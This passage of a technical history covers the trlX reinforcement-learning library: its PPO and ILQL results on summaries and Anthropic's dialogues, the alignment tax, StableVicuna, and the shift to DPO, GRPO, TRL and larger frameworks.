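The first attempt, which Weights & Biases published in January 2023, covered only PPO and used GPT-J for the policy, the value function and the reward model. The PPO model scored lower than the SFT model on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. OpenAI had seen the same drop. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the summaries are worse, since a summary can be better than the reference without resembling it. But the report had no human evaluation to show that these summaries were better, only samples for readers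 to judge.

Havrilla and colleagues supplied that evaluation in December 2023. They trained four models, from 440 million to 20 billion parameters, with a GPT-J reward model for the PPO runs and ±1 labels for ILQL. Annotators saw one summary from the tuned model and one from an SFT model of the same size, and chose between them. PPO won more than 70% of the comparisons at 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse. (The paper also reports "greater than 10% win-rates" for both methods at most sizes. This must mean 10 points above an even split, because a model that wins 10% of its comparisons is much worse than its rival.)

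ILQL's summaries were clearly shorter than those from PPO and even SFT, yet annotators often preferred them to SFT's because they covered the key points better. This is a good sign for ILQL, because annotators can't have preferred its summaries for being longer.

Havrilla and colleagues say their win rates are comparable to those in the original work. For summaries, this comparison is loose because the OpenAI win rate they plot is for a 6-billion-parameter model against human-written summaries, while the win rates for trlX's models are against SFT models.

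### Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues

The second experiment used conversations Anthropic had collected, each ending with a chosen and a rejected reply from an AI assistant. Havrilla and colleagues trained models of 160 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters on the helpfulness part of the data. For PPO, they added synthetic prompts written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for a total of 200,000 prompts.

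The reward model was again GPT-J, and it was 72% accurate on the test set (71% in the appendix). This is not high when guessing gives 50%, but the alternatives were worse. text-davinci-003 picked the reply that people preferred only 64% of the time. The developers also trained a reward model without human judgments, by assuming that a larger model's reply is better than a smaller one's. It picked the larger model's reply more than 90% of the time, but matched human preferences only 61% of the time.

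PPO models of every size won at least 60% of comparisons with SFT models of the same size, and ILQL models did about as well. Even the smallest model benefited, which is useful for researchers with one GPU. PPO worked without SFT beforehand only at 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters, because smaller models could not raise their reward without it.

These percentages are hard to interpret precisely because Havrilla and colleagues don't state how many annotators took part or how many comparisons they made. A measured win rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70% after 100 comparisons, or 57% to 63% after 1,000. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the small gap between PPO and ILQL on summaries is real. The annotators also didn't compare the two methods directly, only each one with SFT. And a win over an SFT model of the same size doesn't show how a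 small tuned model compares with a larger untuned one, the comparison that gave OpenAI its more striking result.

The dialogue test measured helpfulness, not safety. Under the annotation guidelines, if a user asked for something harmful, harmfulness "SHOULD NOT affect" the choice of the more helpful reply. Annotators rated harmfulness separately, and the paper refers readers to its appendix for those ratings, but the appendix doesn't contain them. These win rates therefore don't support CarperAI's early claim that RLHF greatly reduces the risks of language models.

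Havrilla and colleagues also report that ILQL is much more robust than PPO to overfitting the reward model. This is plausible, since with ±1 labels there is no reward model to exploit. However, they base the claim on qualitative observation and publish no measurement. The paper also gives two different KL coefficients, so it is unclear how strongly they restrained PPO.

### Whether reinforcement learning costs general ability

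OpenAI had reported that its instruction-following models got worse at some standard benchmarks, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Havrilla and colleagues could separate the effects of SFT and PPO because they had models trained with PPO but not SFT. They conclude that the tax comes mainly from SFT. Of their six benchmarks, the largest changes were on LAMBADA, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

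| Training | LAMBADA, 6.9B | TriviaQA, 6.9B | LAMBADA, 20B | TriviaQA, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 0.564 | 0.151 | 0.720 | 0.259 |
| SFT | 0.398 | 0.027 | 0.505 | 0.041 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.409 | 0.030 | 0.529 | 0.037 |
| PPO without SFT | 0.605 | 0.149 | 0.618 | 0.227 |
| ILQL | 0.557 | 0.149 | 0.709 | 0.251 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model fits the paper's conclusion well. SFT cut its LAMBADA score by 0.166, PPO after SFT changed the score little, and PPO alone raised it. The 20-billion-parameter model fits less well. PPO without SFT improved its scores slightly on four of the six benchmarks but cut its LAMBADA score by 0.102, almost half the drop from SFT at that size. The paper's appendix describes the effect of pure reinforcement learning as negligible, which is wrong for this case.

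It is also unclear whether SFT itself did the damage or only SFT with these settings. Its learning rate was at least six times PPO's, it had no KL penalty, and PPO could change only the top eight layers. The ILQL results add to the doubt, because trlX's ILQL code normally includes a supervised loss on the same kind of data, yet the ILQL models kept nearly all their ability. A run of SFT with a lower learning rate and the same layers frozen as in PPO would have helped to settle this. Part of the drop on TriviaQA may come from the form of the answers rather than lost knowledge, because a model that has learned to chat can fail to answer in the short form that the test requires.

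Havrilla and colleagues report no human win rate for PPO without SFT. A model that training barely changed would also show no alignment tax, so the good benchmark scores mean little without evidence that the model became a better assistant.

### ILQL against other methods

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues later tested offline methods on Anthropic's dialogues, using models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). ILQL did worse than advantage-weighted regression, a simpler method that imitates the answers in the data but gives better ones more weight. Offline training added little after SFT. Snell and colleagues had found the opposite order on a dialogue game with GPT-2. Their way of steering generation scored −5.57, while the weighted-imitation alternative scored −5.96 and was far more sensitive to settings. The ranking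 seems to depend on the task, and neither test used models as large as trlX's.

In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) kept ILQL's central idea of steering a language model with learned values, but changed how the values are learned. The frozen model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and a separate network learns to predict the score from a partial answer. During generation, this network evaluates only the most likely next tokens, whereas ILQL's Q-head must estimate values for the entire vocabulary, most of which the data never cover.

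With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, their method beat PPO in 60% of summary comparisons and also beat DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. In a test reported in an appendix, it outperformed a version of ILQL they had adapted to online data. Steering a model by learned values can therefore compete with PPO, but ILQL may not be the best way to learn them.

None of these experiments compares ILQL with DPO on the same fixed dataset. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also classes DPO as offline reinforcement learning in a broad sense, because it learns from data collected in advance, without exploration. A user with a file of preference pairs could use either method for the same purpose, but DPO needs no Q-heads and produces an ordinary language model that runs without special code.

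## Projects that used trlX and the tools that replaced it

### StableVicuna

The most prominent public model trained with trlX is StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters that came out on 28 April 2023, according to Sapling's *stablelm vs stablevicuna*. It started from Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA that had already learned to chat from about 70,000 GPT-3.5 answers. The developers gave Vicuna another round of SFT, used trlX to train a reward model from the result, and then ran PPO. Stability AI lists the data for the first two stages:

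| Stage | Dataset | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | OpenAssistant Conversations | Conversations written and rated by people, in 35 languages | 161,443 messages |
| SFT | GPT4All Prompt Generations | Prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 437,605 pairs |
| SFT | Alpaca | Instructions and answers from text-davinci-003 | 52,000 pairs |
| Reward model | OpenAssistant Conversations | Preferences between replies | 7,213 |
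| Reward model | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness | 160,800 |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | Collective preferences in 18 subject areas | 348,718 |

OpenAI's models wrote most of the SFT data. The Stanford set supplied two-thirds of the preference comparisons, while OpenAssistant, the one set that people had written for an open assistant, supplied 1.4%. If the developers weighted every comparison equally, the reward model learned little from OpenAssistant.

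StableVicuna was less open than trlX. The download held only the differences from LLaMA's weights, so users had to apply to Meta for the original weights and add the differences to them. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence on top of Meta's non-commercial terms. The index's compilers found no paper and no training code, only the script that combines the weights. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the training had trlX and the datasets but would have had to write the training scripts themselves.

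There is no known measurement of what PPO added to StableVicuna. Stability AI compared it with other chatbots of similar size, but a comparison with the SFT model that PPO started from would be more informative. The closest substitute is *FLASK* (2023), which used GPT-4 to grade models on separate skills. StableVicuna did better than Vicuna on logical thinking and worse on the other skills. The gain is more credible than some of the losses, because GPT-4's grades correlated closely with human grades on logical correctness (0.90) but poorly on readability (0.22).

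This comparison still can't isolate the effect of PPO, because StableVicuna had also been through the extra SFT, which may have done harm by itself. *FLASK* analyzed training data and rated Alpaca's instructions as relatively easy and those in Vicuna's original data as moderately difficult. PPO could have partly repaired any damage from the extra SFT or added to it.

### trlX as a baseline

Researchers also used trlX to test new methods, including DPO, which gave developers an alternative to PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO and compared it with PPO on summaries, film reviews and dialogue. All three tests used trlX or models trained with it.

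"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO with other training methods, including PPO, on summarization. Each method was used to further train the GPT-J model that CarperAI had tuned on Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's in 58% of 272 responses, a modest lead compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 64%.

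In the film review task, the model had to write positive reviews, and a classifier supplied the exact reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran trlX's PPO unmodified, then again with normalized rewards and better settings. DPO earned more reward than either version at the same KL divergence. They needed to adjust the code, which supports the trlX developers' finding that PPO is sensitive to its settings.

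The dialogue test went worst for trlX. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model, apparently with about 6 billion parameters, from trlX's example for Anthropic's data. They could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it better than an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the human judgments that Havrilla and colleagues published that December, in which PPO beat SFT at every model size. The public model may have been an early, weaker one. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, so their dialogue result doesn't show that DPO beats a well-trained PPO model.

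Zhu and colleagues took their PPO settings from trlX when they tested Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA). APA drops PPO's clipped ratio and instead moves each token's log-probability toward the starting model's log-probability plus a multiple of the advantage. On Anthropic's dialogues, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training for the models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters, but APA's did not.

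PPO was at a disadvantage in that test because Zhu and colleagues generated 64 answers per round, half the minimum that trlX's developers used, and trained only the last two layers. They tested APA under the same conditions, so it may well be the more robust method, but the result is weaker evidence about PPO with larger batches. They also replaced trlX's value head with a separate network, so they tested the library's settings more than its code.

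### From PPO to DPO and GRPO

DPO has the same goal as PPO: a high reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

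The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

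At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected answer's to −3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. DPO trains the policy with the loss that RLHF uses for the reward model, and it needs no rollouts because both answers are already in the data. It still needs the reference model, but that model can process the whole dataset once before training begins.

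DPO appeared in May 2023, seven months after trlX's release. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, says many groups were then still struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had only been through SFT. People didn't find the right data and settings for DPO until about the fall, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made the method popular.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) brought rollouts back in 2024. It suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with those of the others:

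$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, and every token in an answer shares its advantage. The group's average reward replaces PPO's value estimate, so GRPO needs no value model. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

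According to the package page for Hugging Face's *TRL*, GRPO is more memory-efficient than PPO, and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. GRPO would have saved little memory in trlX, where the value estimate came from an extra output on the policy. Removing the KL penalty would have mattered more, because training would then need no reference model and trlX's Hydra architecture would have no memory to save. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven training frameworks, found that TRL now sets the KL coefficient to zero by default. The penalty is probably less necessary when the reward comes from checking the answer, because the policy has no learned reward model to exploit.

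The rest of trlX would have suited GRPO well because it already generated answers in batches and accepted any reward function, including one that checks answers with a program. But GRPO appeared in February 2024, a month after the developers stopped working on trlX.

### Why development stopped

CarperAI released the last version of trlX, 0.7.0, in mid-2023. The developers last changed the code on 8 January 2024, a month after they presented their paper. When Ecosyste.ms indexed the repository in March 2025, it had about 4,600 stars and 98 open issues, and nobody had formally archived it. The README still lists PPO and ILQL as the library's reinforcement learning algorithms and has no notice that development has ended. The developers have given no known public explanation, so any account of why development stopped is an inference.

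The move to DPO may explain only part of trlX's decline. Releases had already stopped by the time DPO caught on in the fall of 2023, but DPO may be why nobody resumed the work, especially since the developers never added it to the library.

Departures are another possible cause. According to Ecosyste.ms, Castricato published version 0.4 and Jonathan Tow published the next three. Castricato's 2023 biography lists his CarperAI post as a past one. A small project can stall when its founder leaves, but this evidence doesn't show who was still working on trlX or why they stopped.

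trlX was also expensive to maintain. The Hydra architecture needs its own code for each model family. The release notes that Ecosyste.ms preserves list separate additions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and a later repair to the LLaMA version. Each new model family meant more work, and an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library could break what already worked.

At one point the developers pinned Transformers to version 4.27.1 or earlier, which would have excluded models that needed a newer version. A later change in the same release upgraded the dependencies, so the pin is weak evidence for the cause. It is an example of the upkeep that trlX has lacked since January 2024.

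Competition from Hugging Face's *TRL* seems the strongest explanation. trlX's main advantage had been the size of the models it could train. On 9 March 2023, Hugging Face published a guide, listed in TRL's documentation, to training 20-billion-parameter models by RLHF on one consumer GPU. That matched the largest size trlX could handle without NeMo. TRL soon covered the whole pipeline as well. *InstructPatentGPT* (2024) describes using an early version of TRL for SFT, the reward model and PPO on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory. It names trlX as an alternative and advises readers to watch which library proves most promising.

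Hugging Face had a lasting advantage because it also maintains Transformers, which both TRL and trlX depend on. Its developers could adapt TRL as they changed Transformers, while CarperAI's had to keep up with changes made by others. Competition from TRL would have given a shrinking team little reason to continue, though this doesn't prove that it ended trlX.

### TRL after version 1.0

Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on 31 March 2026. The library then had more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, build on its code, so a renamed setting in TRL could break software that thousands of people use. Hugging Face therefore divides the library into a stable part, which includes SFT, DPO, reward modeling and GRPO, and an experimental part, which may change without notice. The package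 had reached version 1.12.0 by late 2026.

PPO is now in the experimental part of TRL. Researchers still use it, but they may have to write more of the code themselves. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for example, reports PPO experiments built on TRL. The researchers rewrote the PPO loop because their method needed a score for each sample within a batch.

The two libraries also differ in how their developers organized the code. trlX's trainers inherited common code from a base class, so when a developer corrected how that class saved weights under DeepSpeed's ZeRO, every trainer that used it got the correction. TRL's developers avoid writing shared base classes of their own. Each trainer extends the general one in Transformers, and the developers copy code between trainers where the methods overlap. For example, large parts of the GRPO trainer match the trainer for RLOO, a related method, almost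 line for line.

Hugging Face justifies this with the history of the reward model. It seemed essential with PPO, DPO didn't need it, and with GRPO a program that checks answers often replaced it. A class designed around any one of these methods would soon have been out of date. The developers had also tried a shared class for judging model outputs and found that it "was never really used".

When code is copied, a bug may need fixing in several places. trlX had this problem even with its base class. Its developers corrected the count of training steps on multiple GPUs for ILQL in version 0.6 and for SFT in version 0.7. The base class probably did not hold trlX back. It already supported PPO, ILQL and SFT, which have little in common, so DPO would probably have fitted too.

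### Larger frameworks and the field in 2026

TRL did not take over trlX's other role, training models too large for simple methods. It can spread a run over several machines, but it has no native tensor parallelism, which trlX had through NeMo. Other frameworks offer this at the price of a harder setup. OpenRLHF and verl both use Ray, a system that coordinates programs across machines, and separate software for fast generation. Hugging Face compared them with TRL in March 2026:

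| | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at scale | Several machines, no native tensor parallelism | Ray, DeepSpeed and tensor-parallel generation | Megatron's three forms of parallelism, tested at 671 billion parameters |
| Setup burden | Low | High | Very high |
| Downloads a month | 3.0 million | 3,600 | 101,600 |
| GitHub stars | 17,800 | 9,200 | 20,200 |

Download counts show that TRL dominates general use, but they are a poor measure of large-scale training because automated systems may install a package thousands of times and a company may train a huge model after installing it once. verl has more stars than TRL but a thirtieth of the downloads.

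ByteDance maintains verl, and OpenRLHF has no company behind it. NVIDIA now maintains a reinforcement learning library of its own, NeMo RL.

People who still want PPO also use these frameworks. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) ran PPO with a modified version of verl on Anthropic's dialogues, the data that trlX's developers had used three years earlier. It used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fifth of the value in trlX's main dialogue runs, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

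Pan traced the code of seven such frameworks, including verl, TRL, OpenRLHF and NeMo RL, and found that new methods now reach users mainly through them. Of 1,598 general training methods published between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 reached any of the seven. Those that did could arrive quickly. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, was in TRL three days after publication and in four more frameworks within a week. A library without active developers can't keep up with this pace.

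trlX is not among Pan's seven frameworks, nor among four others that met the study's criteria. It had more than twice the 2,000 stars that Pan required, so the reason is probably that its development had ended.

In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Zhang, Jia and colleagues checked 14 frameworks, including trlX, for 18 tasks involved in managing training runs, such as recovering from a crash or choosing which version of a model to keep. They found support for nine of the tasks in trlX, 13 each in TRL and NeMo RL, 12 each in verl and OpenRLHF, and six in DeepSpeed-Chat. The counts show only whether a framework has some way of handling a task, not how well it works.

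trlX covered all four of the survey's tasks for updating the policy, including keeping training stable. It covered none of the three for rewards: managing learned reward models, running programs that check answers, and combining several signals into one reward. Most of the newer frameworks in the survey handle at least two of these. trlX's users had to build anything of the kind into their own reward function.
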